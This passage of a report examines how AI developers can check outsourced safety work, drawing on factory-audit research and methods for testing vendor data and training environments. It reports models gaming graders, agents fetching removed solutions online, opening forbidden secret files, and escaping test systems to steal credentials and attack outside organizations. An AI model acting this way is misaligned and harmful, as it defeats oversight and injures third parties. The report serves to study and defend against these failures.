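Delve denies the allegations. It says it does not issue reports, independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and the allegedly fake evidence consisted of standard templates. It also says customers may choose their own auditors and the firms in its network are widely used. Selling templates for board minutes is ordinary. The dispute is over whether Delve presented filled-in templates as records of real events, and whether the auditors accepted them as such.

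It is not obvious who would investigate the allegations. In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, an accountant's commentary, Oliver points out that the AICPA handles accreditation, state boards govern individual accountants, and the Securities and Exchange Commission gets involved when public companies are affected. None of them may be clearly responsible for a private startup's SOC 2 report. No court or professional body appears to have published a finding on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

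The affair is connected to the Mercor breach through LiteLLM, the library in which attackers planted malicious code. LiteLLM advertised both SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certifications. TechInformed reports that TechCrunch identified Delve as the company that had handled them. Digital Today, also drawing on TechCrunch, says that LiteLLM used Delve for two certifications and then publicly cut ties with it. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive, wrote that the company would recertify with Vanta, a competitor of Delve, and was looking for independent auditors, but did not mention Delve. The link is therefore credible, though it rests mainly on TechCrunch's reporting. LiteLLM has since announced a new report in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available*.

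The attack does not prove that LiteLLM's earlier certificates were worthless, because attackers can also steal login details from a company with an honest SOC 2 report. A genuine audit might or might not have led LiteLLM to guard its publishing accounts better.

Developers can partly protect themselves with documents they already have. A developer with a hundred suppliers probably has dozens of SOC 2 reports on file, and a simple text comparison would find any that share mistakes. IANS recommends asking the auditor to confirm in writing that it designed and performed its own tests, and finding out whether the auditor has a business relationship with the company that sold the compliance software. A buyer can also pick a few controls and ask to see the evidence behind them. If that evidence includes a record of a board meeting, asking to speak to someone who attended makes it harder for a supplier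 to pass off an invented one.

### ISO/IEC 42001 among AI suppliers

Certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 have spread among large AI companies and their contractors. Infosys announced one in 2024, and Anthropic announced an accredited certificate in January 2025. Unless Anthropic let the certificate lapse, the company was certified the whole time its models were breaking into real organizations from Irregular's test machines.

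That is only one case, and Anthropic might have had more incidents without the certificate. A good management system should also help a company learn from its failures, and Anthropic did search its records and tighten its rules. But the case shows that a company can have a certified process without a working control. A developer mainly worried about containment should not treat a vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof of it.

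No published study appears to compare certified and uncertified AI suppliers on mislabeled data, security breaches, failed containment or any other outcome. The standard is new, and the ISO/IEC 42006 rules for its auditors are even newer. Time alone won't produce such a study, because no public register records open test machines or bad batches of labels. The accident studies were possible because employers in the United States and Denmark report injuries whether or not they have a certificate. Even a count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because a certified supplier with better monitoring might discover and report more of them.

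Developers could collect some of the data themselves. A developer could record its data vendors' error rates for a year before and after certification, along with the error rates of vendors that never certified. It could then separate the effect of certification from selection, much as Viswanathan and colleagues did. Several developers would probably have to pool their records to have enough vendors for a fair comparison.

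A newer certificate is meant to cover the AI systems themselves. In *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, Bramwell (2026) reported in October that the AICPA had joined with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company to offer what they call the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. Business risk differs from safety, since the people a model harms may not be customers of the company that runs it. The link with insurance could still be valuable, because an insurer that covers certified systems has to pay when they fail. It therefore has a reason to record how often they fail, and it loses money if the certificate is too easy to get.

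## Whether monitored factories became safer and fairer

Clothing and shoe brands have monitored their suppliers long enough for researchers to compare the same factories years apart. Audits alone seem to have achieved little on average, but some factories improved a good deal, usually where a buyer or a government did more than inspect.

### Nike's suppliers

In *Does Monitoring Improve Labor Standards?* (2007), Richard Locke, Fei Qin and Alberto Brause analyzed Nike's own audit records for more than 800 suppliers in 51 countries from 1998 to 2005. In Nike's most detailed audit, factories scored about 65 percent on average, and scores ranged from about 20 to over 90 percent.

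Only about 20 percent of one company's supplier factories improved their compliance rating over time, while almost half kept the same rating and 36 percent got a worse one, according to the summary by Egels-Zandén (2014) in *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct*. That is a poor result for a company that spent heavily on audits and had a reputation as a leader in the field. Some of the decline may reflect auditors getting better at finding violations, which would lower the rating of an unchanged factory.

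Factories tended to do better when they had foreign owners or were in countries with strong labor regulation. Those with about 1,000 workers or fewer also tended to do better than those with more than 10,000. Compliance was better at factories that could schedule their work well. But ratings varied widely even within one country. An auditor can't change a country's labor law or a factory's owner, but a buyer can make scheduling easier by changing its orders less often.

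The scores also missed important differences. *Improving Work Conditions in a Global Supply Chain* compares two unionized factories in Mexico that sewed T-shirts for Nike and had very similar audit scores, though one was a much better place to work. Its sewers worked in small teams, shared tasks and had some say in how they did them. They earned more than workers at the other factory, yet labor cost about 11 cents per shirt, compared with 18 cents at the other.

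### Why good practices had so little effect

*Field opacity and practice-outcome decoupling* (Kuruvilla, Liu and colleagues, 2020) explains the weak results without assuming that brands act in bad faith. A "field" here is all the organizations involved in regulating labor standards, such as brands, auditors and suppliers. It is opaque when these organizations can't easily see what the others do or which practices lead to which results. In an opaque field, brands can carry out their programs as planned without improving workers' lives, which is the gap between means and ends described earlier.

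*Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles, 2021), a review of Kuruvilla's book, describes three sources of this opacity. First, buyers can't accurately measure what suppliers do. Second, suppliers work under several buyers' codes and under different national laws and customs. Third, this variety makes it hard to tell which measure caused an improvement. Suppose a factory serves six brands. One brand trains the factory's supervisors, another pays for a clinic, and the government raises the minimum wage in the same year. If fewer workers quit, both of those brands may credit their own programs and keep paying for them, even if only the wage increase mattered.

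Kuruvilla and colleagues used data from a clothing supplier and a home products retailer. Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, a summary for managers, reports that a Chinese factory's audit score did not predict its violations of rules on wages, hours, overtime pay and social insurance. Neither did the number of years it had supplied the buyer or the share of its output that the buyer took. Factories had fewer violations if they were foreign-owned, larger or more remote.

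The result on size conflicts with the Nike study, which suggests that size has no consistent effect. The result on the buyer's share and years of supply seems to conflict with the Gap study, where long-standing suppliers improved, but only after Gap threatened their orders. A long relationship may give a buyer power that has no effect until the buyer uses it.

Opacity can also lead buyers to write uniform, easily checked rules with strong penalties. More suppliers may then follow the rules, including suppliers for whom the rules do little good. For AI developers, the problem is probably worse in data work than in containment. Closing a test machine's internet connection fairly directly limits what a model can reach. The quality of medical ratings may depend on the raters' pay, training, instructions and time, and a developer that changes all four at once won't learn which one mattered.

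How much audits achieve also depends on the type of violation. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Corporate Social Responsibility Programs are No Substitute for Workers' Rights* analyzes 805 audits by the Fair Labor Association from 2002 to 2010. The association reported that factories at least partly corrected an average of 72 percent of all violations, but 38.5 percent of violations of freedom of association, such as punishing people who try to form a union. Violations of freedom of association made up 5 percent of what auditors found, but a third of what workers and their representatives alleged in complaints.

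The author argues that safety and wage rules protect a brand's reputation, while unions limit managers' power without helping the brand. That is plausible, but violations of union rights are also harder to see and fix than a blocked exit. About half of the factories in the program were in China and Vietnam, which did not permit independent unions, so those factories could not have fully complied.

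### Toy factories that improved

Egels-Zandén reached a more favorable conclusion after studying four toy factories in Guangdong, in southern China, in 2004 and again in 2009. In both years, local interviewers questioned more than 100 workers outside the factories without telling managers, so the findings are better evidence than audit scores. He examined eight requirements that appeared in the codes of the factories' Swedish customers and in Chinese law.

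| Requirement | Factories in violation, 2004 | Factories in violation, 2009 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most six working days a week | 4 | 0 |
| Limits on working hours | 4 | 4 |
| Legal minimum wage | 3 | 0 |
| Extra pay for overtime | 2 | 0 |
| Health and safety training | 4 | 0 |
| Nobody under 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of the employment contract | 1 | 0 |
| Pension and accident insurance | 3 | 2 |

Total violations fell from 21 to 6, out of a possible 32. The rule on hours had some effect even though every factory still broke it. Working weeks of 80 to 100 hours were common in 2004, but in the 2009 peak season three factories worked about 63 to 66 hours and the fourth up to 76. The factories were also meeting a higher standard on pay, because the legal minimum wage had risen from about 40 euros a month to about 100.

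Deception became less common but did not stop. Three factories had coached workers for audits in 2004, and one still did in 2009. By 2009, a factory that had not deceived auditors in 2004 was forging time cards to hide overtime. Another had stopped hiding workers but let people take work home at night and paid them by the piece.

Egels-Zandén attributes part of the improvement to the buyers. Top Toy, the largest of the Swedish retailers, doubled its auditing staff. ICTI CARE, a joint toy industry program, began certifying factories in 2004, so suppliers faced similar demands from most of their customers. Buyers also often punished attempts to deceive auditors more severely than the violations themselves. In the small model described earlier, this harsher penalty makes hiding a problem less attractive and gives a supplier some reason to admit it.

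China's stricter labor law probably helped too, as did a shortage of workers in Guangdong, which gave factories a reason to treat people better. Workers at one factory with 700 employees said about ten people left every day. Egels-Zandén calls improvements with such causes "accidental", and four factories are too few to tell how much each cause contributed. Buyers had not made compliance cheaper. Managers said buyers had pushed prices down and fined them for late deliveries, which is consistent with every factory still breaking the limits on hours.

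The four factories were not typical, because they came from a group of nine that the retailers had considered their best suppliers in 2004. By 2009 the retailers had stopped buying from some of the other five, and those may have improved less. The results are good evidence that a supplier that has faked compliance can later comply much more fully, but not that most suppliers do.

### When audited suppliers improve

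Larger samples suggest when to expect such progress. In a second paper based on thousands of audits, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) found that suppliers improved more when they faced a greater risk of public exposure and had buyers who were more sensitive to it. They also improved more when the monitoring program signaled a cooperative approach and when auditors were highly trained, especially when both were true. Toffel, Short and Ouellet, in *Reinforcing Regulatory Regimes*, found codes most effective in countries with binding commitments to protect workers' rights, a free press and many active nongovernmental organizations.

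Short, Toffel and Yanhua Bird also studied conditions inside factories, using audits of 3,276 suppliers in 55 countries. Suppliers followed codes less closely if they tied workers' pay strongly to output, and more closely if they had a union or a certified management system. Unions and certification were each more strongly associated with compliance when the other was present. Many raters earn a fixed amount per task, so if the result on output pay holds outside factories, data vendors that pay this way may also follow codes less closely.

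The finding on cooperation is hard to reconcile with Gap's experience. Both results could be right if many suppliers in the larger sample already feared losing business after public exposure. But these are associations drawn from audits, and a supplier that learns to hide its violations will also appear to improve.

### Lean production at Nike's suppliers

Nike also tried to change how its clothing suppliers organized production by teaching them lean manufacturing, a method developed at Toyota. Teams of workers learn several tasks, correct faults as they arise and keep few unfinished goods waiting. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (Distelhorst, Hainmueller and Locke, 2017) compared changes in compliance at factories that adopted the method with changes at other factories over the same period. It used more than 1,800 audits of 300 factories in 11 countries from 2009 to 2013, according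 to a summary by Harvard Business School.

Lean production reduced serious noncompliance with labor standards, mainly on wages and hours, by about 15 percentage points. It had no measurable effect on health, safety or environmental standards. Distelhorst and colleagues think lean production changed how factories treat their workers. A factory that has trained people to do several jobs and spot faults loses more when they quit, so it has a reason to pay them properly. If lean production had simply made managers more competent, safety should have improved as well.

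Suppliers in India, Thailand, Malaysia and Vietnam improved noticeably, but those in China did not. Most factories in Sri Lanka already had good ratings and little room to improve. Chinese factories typically had much lower ratings, so this doesn't explain their lack of improvement. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How to Improve Working Conditions in the Developing World*, Hainmueller says the cause is hard to identify and suggests that workers' ability to protest or go to court may matter. Factories did not adopt lean production at random, so better-run ones may have adopted it sooner.

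The lack of an effect on safety suggests that helping a vendor produce better work may improve how it treats its staff without making it any better at containing a model. AI developers would probably need to provide separate training in containment.

### Safety committees in Bangladesh

The economist Laura Boudreau ran a randomized trial of buyers enforcing a safety law at their suppliers. *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, an early version of her paper, describes the trial as the first experimental evidence on private enforcement of labor law by multinational companies in a developing country. Before the trial, it was unclear whether buyers would monitor seriously, whether suppliers could improve their practices, and whether the extra protection would make suppliers less competitive.

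Bangladesh requires larger factories to have a safety committee of workers and managers, but many had none, or had one only on paper. Boudreau worked with 29 clothing companies in the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a group of mainly North American brands. She randomly divided 84 of their supplier factories into two groups, and for most of a year the companies enforced the law in only one group, with training and follow-up on what the committees did.

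Factories in that group complied better with the law, and their committees became somewhat more effective. Physical safety and workers' awareness of it improved slightly. Boudreau found no clear drop in productivity. Most of the gains came from well-managed factories, so a buyer may need to help a badly run supplier with basic management before a committee can achieve much.

Because it used random assignment, this trial is the strongest evidence that a buyer's enforcement can change practice at suppliers, though the effect was modest. The trial doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of the pressure, and it took place in a country where brands were under intense scrutiny.

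### The Bangladesh Accord

That scrutiny followed the Rana Plaza collapse of 2013. Within weeks, brands and two global union federations signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which grew to include more than 200 brands and about 1,600 factories. Most agreements between multinationals and unions are voluntary, but *Decent work in a globalized economy* (2021), a volume from the International Labour Organization, says the Accord is legally binding because its signatories wanted it to be.

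The Accord placed duties on the buyer as well as the supplier. A brand had to require its suppliers to accept inspections and repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. It also had to agree to prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable for the factory, whether through loans, joint investment or better business. If a factory closed for repairs, it had to keep paying its workers for up to six months. Unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the decision.

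Independent engineers inspected the factories and published each report with a repair schedule. By autumn 2014, they had found more than 80,000 hazards at about 1,100 factories, or over 70 per factory. The social audits that Kuruvilla considered reliable found about five health and safety violations each. The two counts cover different countries and use different definitions, but the gap suggests that general auditors can miss many of a building's hazards.

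By the Accord's own figures, factories had repaired about 85 percent of the hazards found in the first inspections when the original agreement expired in 2018, and over 90 percent by 2020. These figures include some repairs that factories had reported but engineers had not yet verified. Many factories also missed their deadlines, and a much smaller share of factories had completed every repair. Still, the hazards included missing fire doors and overloaded columns, which a factory can't fix just for the day of an inspection.

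In 2016 the unions used their power against brands by starting two arbitration cases. They accused the brands of failing to make suppliers repair hazards on time and of not making the repairs affordable. Both cases ended in settlements. In one, announced in January 2018, a brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers.

The Accord's binding terms may not fully explain its results, however. *Decent work in a globalized economy* notes that the Alliance left out trade unions and had no comparable agreement with them. The Alliance nevertheless reported at the end of 2018 that its factories had completed 93 percent of their repairs. Both groups sent engineers, published results and cut off factories that refused to cooperate, so any of these practices could have mattered more than the unions' right to sue. The Alliance may also have worked harder because critics were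 comparing it with the Accord. Nobody randomly assigned factories to the two groups, and each group measured its own progress.

Factory owners objected that foreign brands set the requirements while local companies paid for most of the repairs. Government officials and owners also saw the Accord as an intrusion. In 2020, after a long court dispute, a national body that includes factory owners took over its work. Labor researchers complained that brands were paying factories less, which made repairs and higher wages harder to afford. Mark Anner calculated that the price brands paid for a common type of cotton trousers fell by about 13 percent in the five years after Rana Plaza.

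The Accord's coverage also had gaps. In July 2017, a boiler explosion at Multifabs, a factory on its list, killed 13 people. The Accord's engineers had been inspecting structures, wiring and fire safety, but not boilers. The program also excluded workshops that received orders without the brand's knowledge.

### What the successful programs had in common

No program had every feature that might explain success, and most introduced several at once. The third column below shows which features researchers have tested and which were present but untested.

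| Feature | Where it was present | How well tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sanctions that bind the buyer | The Accord | Not tested separately, and the Alliance reported similar repair rates |
| Workers who can raise problems | The Accord's complaint system and Boudreau's committees | A randomized trial of committees, but not of protection from retaliation |
| Published findings | The Accord, the Alliance and the Fair Labor Association | Some evidence from Cambodia |
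| Help with the cost of repairs | The Accord, at least in its terms | Not tested separately |
| Skills | Lean training and Boudreau's committees | Lean training tested without random assignment, and committee training only as part of a package |

In Cambodia, an International Labour Organization program resumed publishing factories' names with their results in 2014. The economist Raymond Robertson found in *Lights On* (2020) that compliance rose afterward. *Public Disclosure of Supplier Labor Standards*, by Li, Kuruvilla and colleagues, also examines disclosure as a way to make suppliers accountable. Disclosure would be among the cheapest of all these features to copy.

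AI supply chains have little of this so far. No developer is known to have signed an agreement that lets raters or their unions take it to arbitration over conditions at a vendor. OpenAI's contracts give it rights over its suppliers, but a nurse in Manila can't enforce those contracts against OpenAI. The published accounts of the 2026 break-ins came only after harm had occurred, and no public register lists inspections of data or evaluation vendors. Anthropic's list of containment practices could be the basis for training testers, but it is not itself a training program. Private contracts mostly hide whether developers pay vendors extra for safety measures.

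### Whether data workers can report problems

Raters often know things that an audit would miss, such as whether colleagues use chatbots or reviewers read what they approve. Some have begun to organize. In May 2023, more than 150 workers in Nairobi whose employers served companies such as Meta and OpenAI voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. Data workers in Kenya founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, and that April unions from several countries formed a global alliance of content moderators. Since about 2009, workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk have been able to use a tool called Turkopticon to review the people who give them tasks.

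These groups let workers compare experiences and speak publicly without having to come forward alone. None is known to have the powers that unions had under the Accord, and speaking up remains risky. According to Silva, GlobalLogic workers lost their jobs after raising concerns. A vendor can also punish a freelancer more quietly by sending fewer tasks, and confidentiality agreements may leave workers unsure what they are allowed to report.

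Many vendors may have a complaints procedure, since the Responsible Business Alliance's code, on which OpenAI and Scale AI draw, calls for confidential reporting without retaliation. But a rater who tells a vendor that its second reviews are fake is complaining to the company that benefits from them. A complaints channel run by an outside body and paid for by the developer would avoid this. The developer could link to it in the rating software to reach people who work from home or for third-tier suppliers. It could also have the outside body check whether raters who complain get less work afterward, as long as their names are kept from the vendor.

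Scattered workers can organize, though it is difficult. Seafarers work worldwide, often under the flags of countries with weak rules, yet they have had a global agreement on pay and conditions since 2001. *Decent work in a globalized economy* says this happened partly because responsible shipowners also wanted to stop rivals from undercutting them. Data vendors that pay for breaks and proper reviews might likewise benefit from a common minimum standard, although they have no global employers' body like the shipowners'.

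Reporting channels are less useful for evaluation vendors. Halluminate, which makes training environments, had nine employees. At a testing firm that small, managers could easily guess who had complained. A channel also would not have revealed the open connection at Irregular if nobody there knew about it. A developer has to find that kind of fault by testing the machine.

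## Checking the delivered work instead of the supplier

A finished shirt looks the same whether the person who sewed it worked 40 hours that week or 80, so a clothing brand has to inspect the factory to check working hours. AI suppliers deliver data, code, training environments and logs, and a developer can test much of this itself. It can have specialists re-rate a sample of medical answers, try to cheat a grader, or read everything a model did during a test. A supplier can't pass these checks by improving its practices only while inspectors visit. This is the strongest reason to expect safety requirements to survive outsourcing better in AI than in clothing, but it applies only to requirements whose violation can be detected in the delivered work.

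### Hidden items with known answers

A developer can check a vendor's work by mixing in items whose answers it knows. Suppose specialists have agreed on the right ratings for several hundred medical answers, and the developer scatters these, unmarked, among the 50,000 it sends to its data vendor to be rated by nurses. Suppose also that a careful nurse rates 95 percent of them correctly and a nurse who skims rates 75 percent correctly. If each nurse gets 20 hidden items and must rate at least 17 correctly to pass, fewer than 2 percent of the careful nurses will fail, and about 77 percent of the skimmers will.

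The position of the hidden items in an order affects the accuracy a buyer measures. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026), an article on China's trade in AI data, describes suppliers that label the first 5 percent of an order carefully and pad out the rest. In its example, an order worth 5 million yuan passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The article draws on people in the trade and gives no figure for how common the practice is. If the careful labels are right 95 percent of the time and the padded ones 60 percent, a buyer that tests only the first batch will measure 95 percent accuracy. Spreading the hidden items across the order will give about 62 percent, the accuracy of the whole order.

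Hidden items catch carelessness and guessing, but they miss a nurse who secretly uses a chatbot that answers correctly. They also stop working if nurses recognize the items and share the answers. And they test mostly the easier cases, because an item has a known answer only if the specialists agreed on one.

### Agreement between raters

For the remaining items, the developer can have two nurses rate the same answer independently and see how often they agree. The raw percentage is misleading when most answers are safe, because two people who nearly always click "safe" will nearly always agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

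kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. Suppose two nurses each rate the same 100 answers. They both call 85 safe and 5 dangerous, and each calls a different 5 of the remaining 10 dangerous. Their observed agreement is 90 percent. Each nurse called 90 percent of the answers safe, so by chance they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

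Now suppose the second nurse stops reading and clicks "safe" every time, while the first still calls 10 answers dangerous. They agree on 90 percent, as before. But the agreement expected by chance is now also 90 percent, so kappa is 0. A developer that looked only at the percentage of agreement would not notice any difference.

A low kappa could come from careless raters, vague instructions, or answers on which good nurses differ, and the score alone doesn't show which. A high kappa shows only that the raters are consistent. Two nurses who paste every answer into the same chatbot will agree almost perfectly, even if the chatbot's ratings are wrong.

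The same caution applies when AI models do the rating. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had two models judge whether each of 169 program fixes was wrong. They agreed on 79 percent of the fixes (kappa 0.58). A third model reviewed a random 40 of them and agreed with the first on 90 percent (kappa 0.77). All three models were versions of Claude and no person labeled any of the fixes, so the models could have agreed because they made the same mistakes.

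### Testing a training environment before use

A bad training environment can do more damage than a bad label, because the model makes its own training data by acting in the environment. Auriel W, who has worked on reinforcement learning for Google's Gemini models, listed common faults in a guest post for the newsletter Latent Space in June 2026. In one of her examples, a simulated sales system returns out-of-date records. The model makes a sensible decision based on them, loses reward for it and learns to avoid the correct procedure. In another, the grader rewards a customer support model for marking a complaint "resolved", so the model learns to do that without solving the problem. As a rule of thumb, she suggests that if the environment itself fails in more than 5 percent of attempts, the developer should fix it before blaming the model.

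Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees said they want a model to succeed at a new task at least 2 to 3 percent of the time, or once in 64 or 128 attempts, because a task that no model ever solves may be impossible. But the one success may have been a cheat, so a task that nobody can do honestly would still pass this check if it had a loophole. Anthropic has found that environments of this type, along with others that are open to cheating, contribute disproportionately to bad behavior in models. A blind solve, in which another person completes the task without having seen the answer, would expose an impossible task but takes an expert's time.

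The buyer can also test a delivered environment by trying to cheat it. Rajan asked AI models to write wrong fixes for 49 public coding tasks and ran each task's tests to see whether they accepted them. On 22 percent of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a fix that passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct one. The newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so on an average of 58 percent over three runs. Some of those fixes may be acceptable alternatives, and counting only failures on cases that the task describes lowers the newer model's figure to 22 percent. Both models also saw part of the correct fix, which a model in training would not. Even so, the gap between the two models means that an environment that passes inspection on delivery may fail a year later without anyone changing it. A developer would have to repeat the test whenever it has a stronger model to train.

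All of Rajan's checks on the 49 tasks, including these attacks, cost less than $15 in model fees. But an automated review can fault sound tests and approve flawed ones. In three of the 14 tasks that the first attack seemed to defeat, the attacker had reproduced the correct fix and presented it as a cheat. Rajan also had a model write new tests to close the loopholes, and 62 percent of those that ran to a clear result rejected the correct fix. Another model judged whether the surviving tests blocked the cheat. Of its favorable verdicts that could be checked by running the code, 38 percent were wrong. A buyer should therefore run the code wherever possible rather than rely on a model's opinion of it.

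Closing one loophole may not be enough to prevent cheating. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports that three leading models, when told to cheat, succeeded on 22 percent of 1,860 benchmark tasks, and often found several ways to cheat on the same task. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes the training of teams of AI agents. After its developers removed the solutions to a set of coding tasks from the files that the agents could read, agents in 24 of 66 sessions fetched the solutions from the internet.

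The Avalon-M1 developers audited their environments before training began, but they still made 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during training. Sixty environments gave away some form of the reference answer. The developers discovered many types of fault only by reading what the agents did, and they reviewed between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions at a time, every one to three days. They recommend a test that any buyer could copy, which is to submit an empty answer, or the same answer every time, and check that it scores about zero.

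Xiaomi, a Chinese technology company, used a similar two-stage process for its MiMo models. It had AI agents look for loopholes before training, then audited the logs during training and withheld the reward for any attempt confirmed as cheating. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that such attempts stayed below 2 percent of the total throughout, though this excludes any cheating that Xiaomi's checks did not confirm.

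None of these studies measured environments that a developer had bought from a vendor. The tasks Rajan attacked are public, and the two developers do not report how many of their environments came from paid suppliers. Private environments might be better, because a customer is paying for them, or worse, because fewer people can look for faults.

### Anthropic's faulty training environments

Anthropic has described falling behind on its own checks. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on a model called Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. By spring the company was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for roughly a month, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass review again before going back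 into use.

During the freeze, Anthropic flagged over 10 percent of these environments for problems including graders a model could cheat, broken tasks and wrong settings. But human reviewers dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. It could also measure how often reviewers make this mistake by hiding environments it knows to be flawed in their queue.

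Anthropic has not published what share of the flagged environments came from outside vendors. Its account refers to "environment owners" and the environments "they'd built", which could mean its own staff, suppliers or both. Barber and Denain cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, so it probably buys many of them, but that doesn't show whether the bought ones were worse. The 10 percent figure is evidence that training environments often have faults, but it can't be used as a defect rate for vendors.

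Evidence about the vendors is thin. An anonymous poster on X, @SkyeSharkie, who says they worked for a company that sold training data, wrote that nearly all of its environments were rushed. Staff were allegedly encouraged to work around the broken parts so that the grader would confirm a success. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic has some alignment problems* quotes the same person as saying they had heard that Anthropic had paused purchases from data vendors over quality and was expanding its team for checking outsourced data. Anthropic has not confirmed this. The account comes from only one person, though it fits the descriptions given by Auriel W and by Barber and Denain's interviewees, including one lab researcher's complaint about "useless bad environments".

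To find out what such faults can do to a model, Anthropic's researchers trained one the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real environments that contained them. Models had cheated in some of these environments during earlier training, and reviewers had found that cheating was possible in the others. Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) report in *Training a misaligned reward seeker* that the resulting model did far more than cheat on its tasks. In simulations of the summer's security incidents, it broke out of its test system, stole login details and attacked other organizations to obtain an answer key. In one simulation, it attacked an outside company's systems after describing them as real. Before this training, the model had never carried out an unauthorized attack in the simulations. The trained model was also willing to give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader.

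The experiment used only environments that were open to cheating. An ordinary training run would contain a small share of them, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm a few would do. Another AI model simulated the systems under attack, and Anthropic does not think that cheating in training was the only cause of the real incidents. Still, the experiment makes the quality of environments a safety matter as well as a commercial one. Training reinforces what a grader rewards, whoever built the grader, so a faulty environment from a vendor would presumably be as harmful as one from the developer's own staff.

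### Replaying the logs

A score shows only that a grader accepted a result. With a complete log, a developer can also see how the model got there, rerun the recorded actions and grade the outcome itself. Rajan did this for 147 successful attempts at 22 tasks from a public benchmark. When replayed, 5 no longer passed, and 4 of the other 142 had passed even though the work was wrong.

Reading the logs also shows which tasks are faulty. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, a judge model read the full logs of 500 successful attempts and flagged 24 as cheating. All 24 came from 10 of the 89 tasks, so a developer could remove most of the problem by repairing a few tasks. But the judge was also an AI model, so Rajan's results are a reason to confirm its verdicts.

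Some rules can be checked only in a log of the work, because breaking them leaves the result unchanged. In *Signed RL Environments* (Ghosh, 2026), AI agents had to replace a leaked access key without opening other services' secret files. They opened one in 11 of 24 attempts. Grading only the finished work would have missed this, because the key could still be replaced correctly. Ghosh's system caught it by recording each action as it happened, outside the agent's reach, with a digital signature that would reveal later editing. When the instructions repeated the rule at the relevant step, agents broke it in none of 24 attempts.

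That design protects the record from the model but not from a supplier that runs the recording system, so the developer would itself have to run that system or hold the signing key. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) describes verifying a supplier's information as an open research problem when there is no direct access to what the information describes.

Log review also depends on searching the right logs, as Anthropic learned when its first search after the Irregular incidents missed one of the break-ins. It can't reveal a conversation, a copied file or a second chatbot window that nobody recorded.

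### What the delivered work can't show

Some defects appear only after training. A developer can look for them with an ablation, which compares a model trained with a supplier's data to one trained without it. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers have begun doing this and blacklisting suppliers whose data is very poor. A supplier can't easily pass an ablation by padding its data, because padded data won't improve the model much. But an ablation takes computing time, and it reveals only the changes that the developer thinks to measure. The model that Anthropic trained on the 80 environments appeared well behaved wherever no grader was visible. Mowshowitz pointed out that its score on an automated alignment audit even improved slightly. A developer that ran only ordinary tests on it might have kept buying the environments.

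A random sample can miss rare defects. Suppose 50 of the 50,000 medical ratings call a deadly answer safe. If the developer has specialists re-rate 500 at random, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample contains none of the 50. Reducing that chance to 5 percent would require re-rating about 3,000. If the developer knows where mistakes are most dangerous, such as in answers about drug doses, it could do better by having specialists re-rate every answer of that kind. Checking each delivery separately also misses faults that arise only when the developer combines the deliveries, a problem Neumann and Singh raise about AI components in general. A supplier acting in bad faith could plant a defect meant to stay hidden during ordinary tests, which would be harder to find than an accidental one.

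Other requirements leave almost no trace in the work. Fifty thousand accurate ratings look the same whether or not the vendor kept a copy and sold it to a competitor, and whether the nurses had breaks or worked through the night, unless tiredness caused enough errors to measure. Huxiu also reports that some Chinese suppliers have experts lend their names to work, so a list of doctors supplied with the data doesn't prove that those doctors produced it. For these requirements, an AI developer is in much the same position as a clothing brand, and product tests may even make matters worse if the developer stops visiting suppliers because the results are good.

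The table groups the main requirements by where a check is likely to be most informative to the buyer. The grouping is an inference from the methods above, and some requirements need checks in more than one place.

| Requirement | Where to check it | What to look for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raters judge answers correctly | The delivered work | Errors on hidden items spread across the whole order |
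| Raters apply the same standard | The delivered work | A low kappa on items that two people rated |
| Graders don't reward cheating | The delivered work, then logs throughout training | Wrong or empty answers that score well |
| Test machines stay sealed | Continuous records | Any outside connection, in logs that the supplier can't edit |
| Models stay within permitted files and targets | Continuous records | Forbidden actions that leave the result unchanged |
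| People do the rating themselves | Continuous records | Pasted text and implausible speed |
| The supplier keeps data confidential and deletes it on time | Only at the supplier | Leftover copies, backups and people who still have access |
| Subcontractors work under the same rules | Only at the supplier | Contracts and payments that match the people who did the work |
| Raters get fair pay and breaks, and can refuse disturbing tasks | Only at the supplier, and with raters in private | Payroll records, and raters' own accounts |

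## What the law requires of buyers and auditors

A developer can find out whether a vendor's raters get their breaks only by visiting the vendor and asking, and it may not want to pay for the visit. A law could require the developer to check, or let it file a certificate instead. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor California's law on advanced AI specifically requires a developer to inspect its data vendors or evaluation vendors. The EU has adopted duties that come closer to requiring this, but the earliest starts in December 2027.

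### The AI Act

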